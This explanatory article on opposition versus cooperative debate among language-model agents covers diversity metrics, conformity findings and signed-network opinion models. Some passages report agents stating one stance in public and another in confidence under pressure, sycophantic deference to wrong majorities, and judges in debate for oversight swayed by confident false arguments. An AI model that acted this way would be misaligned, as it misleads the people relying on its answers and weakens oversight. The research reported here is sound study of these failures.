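# Opposition between language-model agents as a source of divergence, compared with cooperative debate

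## What is non-cooperative interaction between agents, and how does it differ from debate?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A language-model agent is such a model with a role or memory that lasts over several turns and a connection to something outside it, such as a user, a set of tools or other agents. In *Large Model Based Agents*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) list four parts of a typical agent: interaction, planning, action and memory.

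Groups of agents usually work in rounds. In each round, every agent writes some text, and the program that runs them adds it to a shared history. That history goes into each agent's prompt, the text the model reads before it writes again. So an agent's next output depends a good deal on what the others wrote and on its instructions for responding to it.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each write a short poem about a harbour in winter. A writes about gulls and B about ice on the ropes. The operator then tells them to improve each other's drafts. A adds the ice, B adds the gulls, and after a few rounds the two poems are nearly the same. The operator then repeats the exercise from the same first drafts, but tells each agent to make its poem as unlike the other's as it can. A reads about the ice and turns to the summer trade. B reads about the gulls, avoids animals and writes about a ship-owner's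 debts. Only the instruction differs between the two runs, since the models, the subject and the number of rounds are the same.

The second run is an example of non-cooperative interaction, in which an agent has to move away from another agent's output or defeat it, and the two don't have to produce a shared answer. They can still end up with similar outputs. If both agents had switched from winter to the same summer beach in the same round, each would have moved away from the other's last draft, but their new drafts would have been alike.

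### Hostility, competition and assigned roles

"Non-cooperative" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond some kind of opposition. One is a hostile relationship between agents. In *LLM-based multi-agent poetry generation in non-cooperative environments*, Zhang and Eger (2025) divided language models into two groups of poets. Each poet appreciates and learns from the work of its own group, and dislikes and deviates from the work of the other. These relationships form a signed network, in which each link between agents is either positive (friend) or negative (foe). An agent's friends are its in-group and its foes are its out-group. There is no prize or judge. The hostility leads an agent to write differently from its foes but doesn't specify what it should write instead.

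A zero-sum incentive instead rewards agents for beating each other. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told the participants in a discussion that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They write an agent's reward as a weighted sum, λ₁ × (success at the task) + λ₂ × (success against the others), which describes an ordinary debate when λ₂ is zero. The formula doesn't directly reward agents for being different, so if a rival's proposal looks likely to win, an agent may do best to submit nearly the same proposal and praise it more loudly.

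Agents can also be assigned to oppose each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known procedure by Liang and colleagues in which two agents take opposite sides while a third acts as judge and guides the discussion towards a final solution. Like a devil's advocate appointed by a committee, the opposing agent attacks the other's answer because the attack may expose a mistake, and the shared aim is a better final answer.

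The three arrangements differ in what happens if both agents write the same excellent thing. Agents in a hostile relationship have failed, agents in a zero-sum contest have a tie to break because only one can win, and agents in the procedure with a judge have succeeded and can stop. Real systems mix these arrangements (Ma and colleagues also told their agents that the first priority was to complete the task), but this test still shows which one mainly shapes the agents' behavior.

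### Is debate non-cooperative?

In multi-agent debate, agents read each other's answers, criticise them and revise over several rounds before settling on one answer. Sources differ on whether this counts as non-cooperative, and sometimes a single paper treats it inconsistently. When Zhang and Eger review earlier work, they list debate and argument among the non-cooperative interactions. Two pages earlier, they contrast their own use of opposition with debates "aimed at thought correction", because they want opposition to increase variety, not to repair errors. In both places they cite ChatEval, a study by Chan and colleagues in which models discuss the quality of a text.

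The surveys disagree in the same way. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) classifies debate as cooperation because the agents critique and refine each other's contributions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) classifies it as competition, alongside negotiation. *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation* (2026) also calls debate competitive, though it describes the aim as finding errors and refining solutions, an aim the agents surely share. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) makes the more careful claim that competition can emerge in a debate if the agents pursue their own success criteria.

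Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Du and colleagues required the agents to arrive at a common final answer, while Chan and colleagues did not require consensus. Liang and colleagues asked for arguments "in the state of tit for tat" and a judge to manage them. Motger and colleagues defined debate as a discussion in which agents work together on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds.

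That definition supports both sides of the dispute. Some authors call debate competitive because agents attack and rebut each other within a round, while others call it cooperative because the procedure aims at a joint answer. For the study of divergence, the purpose matters more because it determines what the designer does with disagreement that remains after the last round. A debate procedure must resolve that disagreement, by a vote or a judge's decision, whereas a designer who sets up a hostile relationship between agents keeps it as the intended result.

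Debate can also be used for oversight, which does not fit neatly under either description. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this use from debate for generating answers. In oversight, a judge listens to competing arguments to assess answers that it could not produce or check unaided. The debaters never need to agree, but their opposition is meant to help the judge reach a verdict, not to produce more varied arguments for their own sake.

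### What it can mean to diverge

"Divergence" is at least as ambiguous. In the harbour example it meant that two poems grew less alike, but with more agents it can mean several things. *Group divergence* is growth over time in the difference between what two groups write. *Set diversity* is how much the items in one collection differ from each other, whoever wrote them. *Novelty* is how much of the output does not appear in the model's training data. If two agents each copied a different poem from the training data, their outputs would differ greatly from each other but have no novelty.

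When agents answer a question instead of writing a poem, they can differ in *stance*, the answer option or side that each one states. Stance is separate from tone, since an agent can write a scathing reply and still choose the same option as before. Qian found that telling agents to be friendly or hostile changed how much agreement they reported far more than it changed their answers.

What an agent says to its partner may also differ from what it says in confidence. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) measured this *public-private gap* by having each agent produce two versions of every contribution. Only the public version entered the shared history, and the agent was told in its prompt that its partner would not see the confidential one. In the baseline condition, the two versions took different sides about 3% of the time. When the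 scenario made agreeing with the partner advantageous, for example because a career was at stake, the figure for the agent under pressure rose to roughly 40%. Scenarios that reinforced each agent's own role left the gap about the same. This kind of divergence can therefore grow while public stances converge, because an agent may give way in public but not in private. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential version as the model's true belief, and it would be a mistake to do so, because it is a second output under a different instruction.

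A single reply can also show the gap between what an agent says privately and publicly. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent is prompted to write a line marked private, which nobody else will see, and a line marked public, which the group reads. Asking for both together might well produce a different gap from asking separately, so figures from the two designs are hard to compare.

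Finally, a whole discussion can move away from its original question. Ma and colleagues call this *topic shift* and look for a change in the similarity between the answers and the topic over the rounds. Their printed formula counts any debate in which similarity and round number have a statistically significant correlation, without checking its sign, so it would also count a debate that moved closer to its topic. The agents can all shift together, so topic shift can occur without divergence between them. It also doesn't require hostility. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary debates, among agents with nothing to win, often drift from the problem. They score the group's answer after each round, subtract the previous round's score, and count the debate as drifting if the differences add up to a loss. By that measure, most debates on summaries, paraphrases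 and translations drifted, frequently because the agents kept making small changes to the wording.

### Measuring the difference between texts

The oldest of the common measures, distinct-1 and distinct-2, count different words and different pairs of neighbouring words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used them in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to check their progress towards chatbots that did not answer everything with "I don't know". The line "the sea, the sea, the gull" has six words, of which three are different (*the*, *sea*, *gull*), so distinct-1 is 3/6, or 0.5. It has five pairs, of which three are different (*the sea*, *sea the*, *the gull*), so distinct-2 is 3/5, or 0.6. Zhang and Eger compute distinct-2 this way, but Li and colleagues divided the number of different pairs by the number of words, which here gives 0.5, so scores from different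 papers are not always on the same scale. Scores also depend on length. If the line is printed twice, distinct-1 drops to 3/12, although the vocabulary is the same.

Zhang and Eger calculate novelty in a similar way. They count the words (novelty-1) or word pairs (novelty-2) that do not occur in the training set and divide by the total number of words generated. If the training set contained *the* and *sea* but not *gull*, novelty-1 for the line above would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

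Counting words doesn't measure variety in meaning. In one of Li and colleagues' own trials, an extra technique produced "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know", which added lexical variety but no semantic variety. To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, they multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24, and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

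Cosine similarity compares two texts. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted in *The Vendi Score* from the way ecologists count species, measures the effective number of different items in a whole collection. It is 1 if all n items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. The calculation starts with a square table of the similarities between all the items, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself, divided by n. The table's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The two texts above with similarity 0.96 therefore have eigenvalues 0.98 and 0.02 and a Vendi score of 1.10, so they count as hardly more than one text. In an example from Friedman and Dieng, five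 captions that different people wrote for the same picture scored 4.88 on average, while five from a standard text-generation method were in effect three distinct captions.

Friedman and Dieng point out that a high Vendi score does not indicate quality, since random noise would score very well. The score also misses any differences that the embedding does not capture. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found that embeddings built to capture style could not register diversity of meaning. They recommend against the most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, and rank the Vendi score second among general-purpose choices, behind graph entropy. Their test on real text used single sentences from Wikipedia, which are quite different from poems or debates.

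### Why one measure can rise while another falls

The average similarity between poems can stay the same while groups of poets diverge and overall diversity falls. Suppose four poets, A1 and A2 in one group and B1 and B2 in the other, each write a poem, and every pair of poems has a similarity of one third. The Vendi score is then about 3.46. Now suppose A1 and A2 write the same poem, B1 and B2 write another, and the two poems have nothing in common. Similarity between the groups has fallen from one third to zero, so the groups have diverged as far as they can. But the Vendi score has also fallen, to 2, because only two different poems are left. The average similarity over the six pairs is still exactly one third (two pairs at 1, four pairs at 0).

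The example is artificial, but the measures can also move in opposite directions in practice. In one comparison by Zhang and Eger, a change in the training method raised distinct-2 from 0.713 to 0.753 and lowered novelty-2 from 0.237 to 0.160. Distinct-1 fell slightly, so the poems became more diverse by one word count and less diverse by the other. Bad behaviour is also an unreliable guide to drift. On one set of open-ended research questions, Ma and colleagues found that competitive pressure raised their score for hostile and boastful language from 0.25 to 1.15, while topic shift fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

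## Why do debating agents tend to agree?

Agents in an ordinary debate usually end up giving the same answer, and most designers want them to. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that many later studies copy. They gave a question to several copies of one model, GPT-3.5, and let each copy answer alone. They then added the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and asked for an updated response that used those answers as advice. They called this the consensus prompt. The agents almost always reached a consensus, though nothing in the procedure guarantees one. Du and colleagues found the models "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. When they worded the prompt to make the agents more stubborn, the debates lasted longer and the final answers improved.

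With three agents and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a simple vote among separate answers. On school mathematics, debate reached 85%, compared with 77% for a single agent and 81% for the vote. Each test had only a hundred problems, and the gap between debate and the vote on school mathematics is about as large as the error bars.

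Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, addressed a different problem. A model that rereads its own work tends to stick to its first answer, even a wrong one, which they called "degeneration of thought". To counter it, they used the procedure already mentioned, in which two agents take opposite sides before a judge. After each round, the judge (a third copy of the model) either picks a solution or lets the debate continue. In one of their puzzles, a small circle rolls once around a circle with three times its radius, and the model must say how many times the small circle turns. Alone, the model kept answering three. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, so the answer is four. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0%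 alone, 27.5% when it reviewed its own answer and 37.0% with debate.

Liang and colleagues also reported that debate more than doubled diversity in a translation task, from 19.3 to 49.7 on their scale. But the debate figure compares the first agent's translation with that of a second agent told to disagree with it, so it mostly reflects the second agent following its instructions. The judge then kept only one solution. Agents told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time, but this greater opposition did not produce the best translations. Liang and colleagues guessed that the agents had begun arguing to win.

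*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the third early procedure, used agents as referees who discuss which of two chatbot answers is better, without telling them to agree or to oppose each other. Each referee has its own role description, and the final verdict is a majority vote, or an average if the task calls for scores. On 80 questions, discussion raised agreement with human verdicts from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT, and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4, a gain of two questions. When every referee had the same role description, discussion brought no real gain over a single referee.

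### One round with three agents

One problem in Du and colleagues' paper describes a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Suppose agents A and B answer 595, while agent C miscounts the rubies and answers 225.

The program now writes each agent a new prompt containing A's 595, B's 595 and C's 225. The prompts differ only in which answer is marked as the agent's own. C reads two derivations that contradict its own, checks that 175 − 35 is 140, and changes its answer to 595. A and B each read one derivation that supports their answer and one that contradicts it, and keep their answer. If the program passes on only the latest answers, no prompt in the next round contains 225, so the agents no longer have conflicting answers to debate.

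If A and B had made the mistake and C had been right, the program would have done the same things. C would have read two derivations of 225 and would have had to reject both to keep its correct answer. The procedure favours whichever answer has more supporters, so the correct answer has an advantage only if the arguments for it are better.

Real agents don't always correct their mistakes in one step. When Du and colleagues ran this problem with two agents, the mistaken one accepted the other's number of rubies but kept its own wrong rule for the emeralds, and got 560. It reached 595 after another round.

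### Debate for oversight

Debate for oversight, in which only the judge has to reach a verdict, goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had human judges in mind. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe the purpose of such debate as bringing out hidden contradictions for a judge who can interject. If one debater gave in merely to be agreeable, the judge would lose the objections that make the procedure useful. Early agreement is therefore a fault in this kind of debate, whereas debates in Du and colleagues' procedure normally end in agreement.

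The debaters' opposition only helps if the judge can tell a good argument from a forceful one, and later tests of this have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers. In an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025), as described by Wynn and colleagues, one agent stated a true answer calmly and another stated a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer and was highly confident in it. These debates lasted a single round, which leaves little room for rebuttal.

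### The pull of the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024) called one cause of convergence the "tyranny of the majority": when most agents give the same answer, right or wrong, the rest tend to adopt it. They also derived a formula for it, which *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) restates. An agent's chance of giving a particular new answer is proportional to

Σ_θ P(new answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π_j P(answer_j | θ).

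Here θ is a "latent concept", which could be one way of reading the treasure chest problem. The first three factors would apply without any debate. The final product is the effect of debate, and it has one factor for each answer in the previous round.

Suppose two readings are equally likely at the start. Under the first, an agent answers 595 with probability 0.8 and 225 with probability 0.2. Under the second, these probabilities are reversed. Without debate, an agent answers 595 half the time. If a round produces 595, 595 and 225, the probability of those answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the first reading and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the second. The first reading is now four times as likely as the second, and the chance that an agent answers 595 rises to 68%. If all three answers are 595, it rises to 79%. These figures would be the same if 595 were wrong.

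The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that once an agent has settled on a reading of the question, its answer no longer depends on the wording of the question or of the other answers, so a peer's text matters only as a clue to the right reading. The second is that each answer is separate evidence, so three copies of a model that misread a question for the same reason count three times, although they amount to one mistake. The formula also implies that agents running the same model on the same history have the same chance of giving each answer in the next round, whatever they answered before. However, an experiment described below shows that real agents give some weight to which answer was their own. The older averaging models of opinion also tend towards consensus, though Qian notes that they do not distinguish the opinion an agent states from the one it holds.

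Experiments confirm that debating agents tend to settle on the majority's answer. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of agents logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. For agents that began in a wrong majority, the rate was 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and as low as 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked at groups of three that split two to one and later became unanimous. These groups settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

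### Agents with the same training

Most debates use copies of one model, which share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Discussion makes this overlap worse. Batra and colleagues ran three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 2,400 questions. They compared debate with a control called reflection, in which the agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. In a longer run of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at the start were unanimous by the end of debate, compared with about 36% under reflection.

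Batra and colleagues measured how much such agreement is worth as evidence by calculating how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. The formula is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It gives three when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. The result was between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection, in which the agents did not talk to each other, and between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. The agents were therefore far from independent even without talking, and debate removed nearly all the independence they had. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports collective biases of this kind in groups that recommend investments or judge other models' work.

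Mixing different models, a seemingly obvious remedy, does not reliably improve a debate. Estornell and Liu's theory predicts that a range of abilities should help, but Wynn and colleagues often found that it made debate worse, because stronger agents adopted weaker agents' mistakes. Wu and colleagues found modest gains from mixing, but only in teams that already included strong reasoners.

### Second thoughts and deference

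An agent may also change its answer simply because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from peer influence. Five GPT-4o agents each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. The analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, or 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its first answer. In the first it only reconsidered, in the second it also saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

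Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they only reconsidered, in 46.9% when they saw the others' answers and in 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Anyone who watched only the debate would have attributed all these changes to the other agents. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, then switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. That happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases where the agent had kept its answer, or 29.3%.

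Even this stricter figure probably reflects some chance. An agent may keep its answer in one call and change it in the next, and on another test, identical calls to the same model gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. On that test, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. Newer models also vary widely. On the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing any peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Studies of convergence are therefore hard to interpret without this kind of control, and the early studies lacked one for individual changes of answer.

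Some influence remains after this correction, and much of it takes effect before the agent writes any reasoning of its own. Batra and colleagues had agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses. Of the agents that later changed their answers in a debate, 48.5% to 65.4%, depending on the model, already gave their new answer at that point. In the reflection runs, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. In many debates, then, the agent changes its answer before it writes its explanation for the change.

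Agents are also influenced by who appears to have written a message. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing the wording, the odds of the agent choosing that answer over its original one rose by a factor of between two and nearly four. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Describing the peer as having a good record on similar questions also influenced the agents more than calling it a professor, so they were not blindly deferring to rank. A good record is a sensible reason to listen, but the agents had no evidence of it beyond the label.

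Agents can also defer to a peer because its answer comes with text that looks like an argument. Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when it came alone, 78.2% when it came with general text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same material, adopted the answer 20.0% of the time when it came alone. The general text lowered that rate to 11.8%, but the plausible wrong argument raised it to 37.2%.

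Telling agents to prioritise correct answers doesn't seem to solve this. Wynn and colleagues instructed agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers, but the agents still abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

### When agreement improves the answer

When a question has a right answer, debating agents are meant to converge, and a lone agent with a wrong answer should change it. In 349 of the 960 cases that Hao and colleagues counted as conformity, the agent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In 295 it did the reverse, and in 316 it exchanged one wrong answer for another. Whether conforming helps depends heavily on the other agents' answers. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues set the answers of four peers in advance. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% with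 two and 89.2% with three. In the actual debates, almost half of the agents that were wrong and had kept their answers when they reconsidered had no correct peer to learn from.

Debate should also work better if the agents can check each other's steps, as they can with the logic puzzles in Wu and colleagues' study. After debate, the teams' success rate rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% on those with eight. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the agents listening to each other, because a stronger model could break ties and none of the study's six controlled comparisons gave the agents the same extra work without peers. Still, the details fit the idea that disagreement is useful. Other things being equal, puzzles on which the agents' first answers showed no clear majority ended with higher accuracy and less agreement. The rare cases in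 which agents overturned a wrong majority contributed most to the final scores.

Debate has a poor record on tasks where agents can check each other less easily. Wynn and colleagues ran ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On a broad test of knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven groups, in one case from 40.0% to 28.0%. The results were better on school mathematics, where debate raised accuracy in six groups. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier, but the common-sense result is too consistent to attribute to chance.

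Two studies from 2026 found that debate brought little or no gain in accuracy. In Batra and colleagues' study, three rounds of debate beat an initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 for the third. All three agents gave the same wrong answer on a larger share of questions after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Hao and colleagues found that a vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had exchanged their full reasoning or had each reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more text. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer an explanation in *Debate or Vote*. They treat an agent's belief as a tally of support for each option, and each round of debate adds the peers' answers to that tally. If an agent's tally is three to one and it reads two answers for the second option, the tally becomes three to three. These updates move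 beliefs towards whatever the peers happened to answer, so on average they don't make an agent more likely to be right, and most of the benefit usually credited to debate comes from the vote.

Debate can also make later attempts at correction fail. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round removes almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision is unanimous. Replacing the vote with a ballot in which agents verify answers corrected some errors when it came before the debate, but none when it came after. Designers who want agents to check each other's answers should therefore have them do so while they still disagree.

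### When there is no right answer

When a debate has no right answer to check agreement against, the main evidence is how the agents came to agree. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures for debates on subjects such as city planning. One of them, *balance*, is meant to distinguish gradual agreement from sudden collapse. Each agent's stance is a number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the spread of stances in a round is their standard deviation. If the spread never rises, balance is one minus the largest single fall divided by the total fall. A debate whose spread goes 1.5, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 scores 1 − 0.5/1.3, or about 0.62. One that goes 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 scores 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 0.08. The low score is a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove that anything went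 wrong, because one decisive argument would produce the same pattern.

For creative work, agreement may be only a loss. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had each group of agents discuss research ideas and then write one proposal. They ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics for every arrangement they tested, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and collected more than 10,000 proposals in all. They measured set diversity by comparing the finished proposals, so groups that had never communicated with each other could still arrive at the same idea.

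The makeup of the group greatly affected the variety of proposals. Groups of agents playing junior researchers of equal rank had a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model acting as judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88). Seniority alone doesn't explain the gap in variety, since senior characters in a group of equals produced more variety than junior ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

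Adding agents did little to increase diversity. As groups grew from three to seven, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to about 3.3. Within a single discussion, the ideas spread out over the rounds, but around a centre that had largely stopped moving. The agents were elaborating on a direction they had already settled on. Measuring divergence inside one conversation can therefore mislead, because the spread can grow even when every conversation is converging on the same ideas.

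Groups in which each agent wrote its ideas before reading anyone else's began with the most variety. Splitting the agents into subgroups preserved more criticism in the later rounds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapse is caused mostly by the structure of the interaction, not the models. Their runs with GPT-5.1 only partly fit this conclusion. The structures ranked in the same order as before, but the proposals stayed within the same narrow range of ideas under all of them.

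## What do mathematical models predict when agents oppose each other?

Mathematical models of opinion predicted agreement decades before language models began to debate, and they are simple enough to show what changes when some of the agents become foes. In the oldest, the French–DeGroot model, each agent's opinion is a single number, such as its support for a proposal on a scale from −1 to 1. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions:

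x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. If every agent influences every other, directly or through a chain of others, the range normally shrinks until all the agents hold the same opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, discuss the exceptions. Two agents that each completely adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever, although giving a little weight to their own opinions would stop this. Stubborn agents that put all their weight on their own opinions never move, so if two of them disagree, the group can't reach consensus.

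Real communities often stay split. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce two lasting camps. One could assume that agents are stubborn or that they are hostile to each other.

### Opposing and repelling

There are two standard ways to turn hostility into a formula. Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, set them beside the ordinary friendly rule. For a single tie between agents i and j, the rules are:

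- Friendly: x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + α(x_j(t) − x_i(t))
- Opposing: x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + β(−x_j(t) − x_i(t))
- Repelling: x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) − β(x_j(t) − x_i(t))

α is the strength of friendly ties and β is the strength of hostile ties. An agent with several neighbours adds up the changes from all its ties.

Suppose an agent's opinion is 0.5, its foe's is 0.1, and β is 0.1. Under the opposing rule, each moves toward the opposite of the other's opinion. The agent moves toward −0.1 and reaches 0.44, which is closer to the foe's original opinion. The foe moves toward −0.5 and reaches 0.04, so the two are still 0.4 apart. Under the repelling rule, the agent moves to 0.54 and the foe to 0.06, and the distance between them grows to 0.48.

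The opposing rule only makes sense if opinions have an opposite and a neutral point in between, as a stance for or against a proposal does. A poem about a harbour in winter has no single opposite, since a poem about summer or one about a desert could both qualify. The repelling rule needs only a way to measure distance, so it more naturally describes agents that must write differently from each other. Negative decoding, which lowers the scores of words that an out-group model is likely to produce, is closer to repelling than to opposing.

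### Balanced networks

With more than two agents, the outcome depends on the pattern of friendly and hostile ties. A signed network is *structurally balanced* if its members can be split into two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them. When every agent has a tie to every other, the network is balanced exactly when each group of three consists of either three mutual friends or two friends with a common foe. It is unbalanced if any group consists of three mutual foes or an agent whose two friends are foes of each other.

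Shi and colleagues prove one main theorem for each hostile rule. The theorem on opposing ties applies to a connected network with at least one hostile tie, provided the steps are small (α + β must be less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours that any agent has). If the network is balanced, the agents settle into two mirrored camps. Everyone in one camp ends at

(sum of that camp's starting opinions − sum of the other camp's starting opinions) / n,

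where n is the number of agents, and everyone in the other camp ends at the same number with the sign reversed. If the network is not balanced, every agent ends at zero.

The proof for balanced networks works by reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp, which turns all the hostile ties into friendly ones. The agents then reach a consensus by ordinary averaging. Reversing the signs again splits that consensus into two camps with equal and opposite opinions.

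*Spreading and Structural Balance on Signed Networks* (Tian and Lambiotte, 2022) treats influence as walkers that each carry a plus or minus sign and flip it whenever they cross a hostile tie. This model helps explain why an unbalanced network ends at zero. In a balanced network, every loop contains an even number of hostile ties, so a walker always returns to its starting point with its original sign. An unbalanced network has at least one loop with an odd number, and a walker that goes around it returns with the opposite sign. Over time, each agent receives as many minuses as pluses from the same source, and they cancel.

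The repelling rule leads to different results. Suppose the friendly ties alone connect all the agents, and α is less than 1 divided by the largest number of friends that any agent has. Shi and colleagues prove that there is then a critical repulsion strength β*. If β is below β*, all the agents reach a consensus at the average of their starting opinions. If β is above β*, their opinions grow without limit from almost any starting point. The exceptions include agents that all start with exactly the same opinion, because repulsion acts only on differences between opinions. If the friendly ties do not connect all the agents, a single repelling tie of any strength makes the opinions diverge from almost any starting point.

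### Four agents and three rules

In this example, two camps have two agents each. In camp A, A1 starts at 0.5 and A2 at 0.3. In camp B, B1 starts at 0.1 and B2 at −0.1. The camps average 0.4 and 0. Members of a camp are friends, every tie has strength 0.1, and only the rule for ties between the camps varies.

| Ties between camps | Average of A and B after one round | After five rounds | In the long run |
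|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.32 and 0.08 | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Opposing | 0.32 and −0.08 | 0.22 and −0.18 | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| Repelling | 0.48 and −0.08 | 1.28 and −0.88 | no limit |

If all the ties are friendly, each camp's average moves a fifth of the way towards the other's in every round. The gap between the averages shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round, falling from 0.4 to about 0.03 after five rounds.

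Under the opposing rule, both camps' averages fall by the same amount in each round, so the gap between them stays at exactly 0.4. They fall until they are the same distance from zero on opposite sides. Because camp B starts at an average of zero, camp A's average follows the same path as in the friendly case, and it can't be used on its own to tell whether the camps are friendly or opposed. Within each camp, the two members' opinions converge, so the four starting opinions become two.

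Under the repelling rule, the gap grows by a factor of 1.4 each round and reaches about 2.15 after five rounds. The members of each camp stay 0.2 apart because the repulsion from the other camp cancels the attraction within their own. If the scale stopped at 1, A1 would reach that limit in the fourth round.

Only the repelling rule produces group divergence here. The opposing agents are as hostile as the repelling ones, but their hostility only preserves their initial difference, whereas friendly agents would have merged. An experiment that compared opposing agents only with friendly ones would show a large effect after five rounds (a gap of 0.4 against 0.03). It would have to compare the opposing agents with their own starting positions to show that they had not moved apart.

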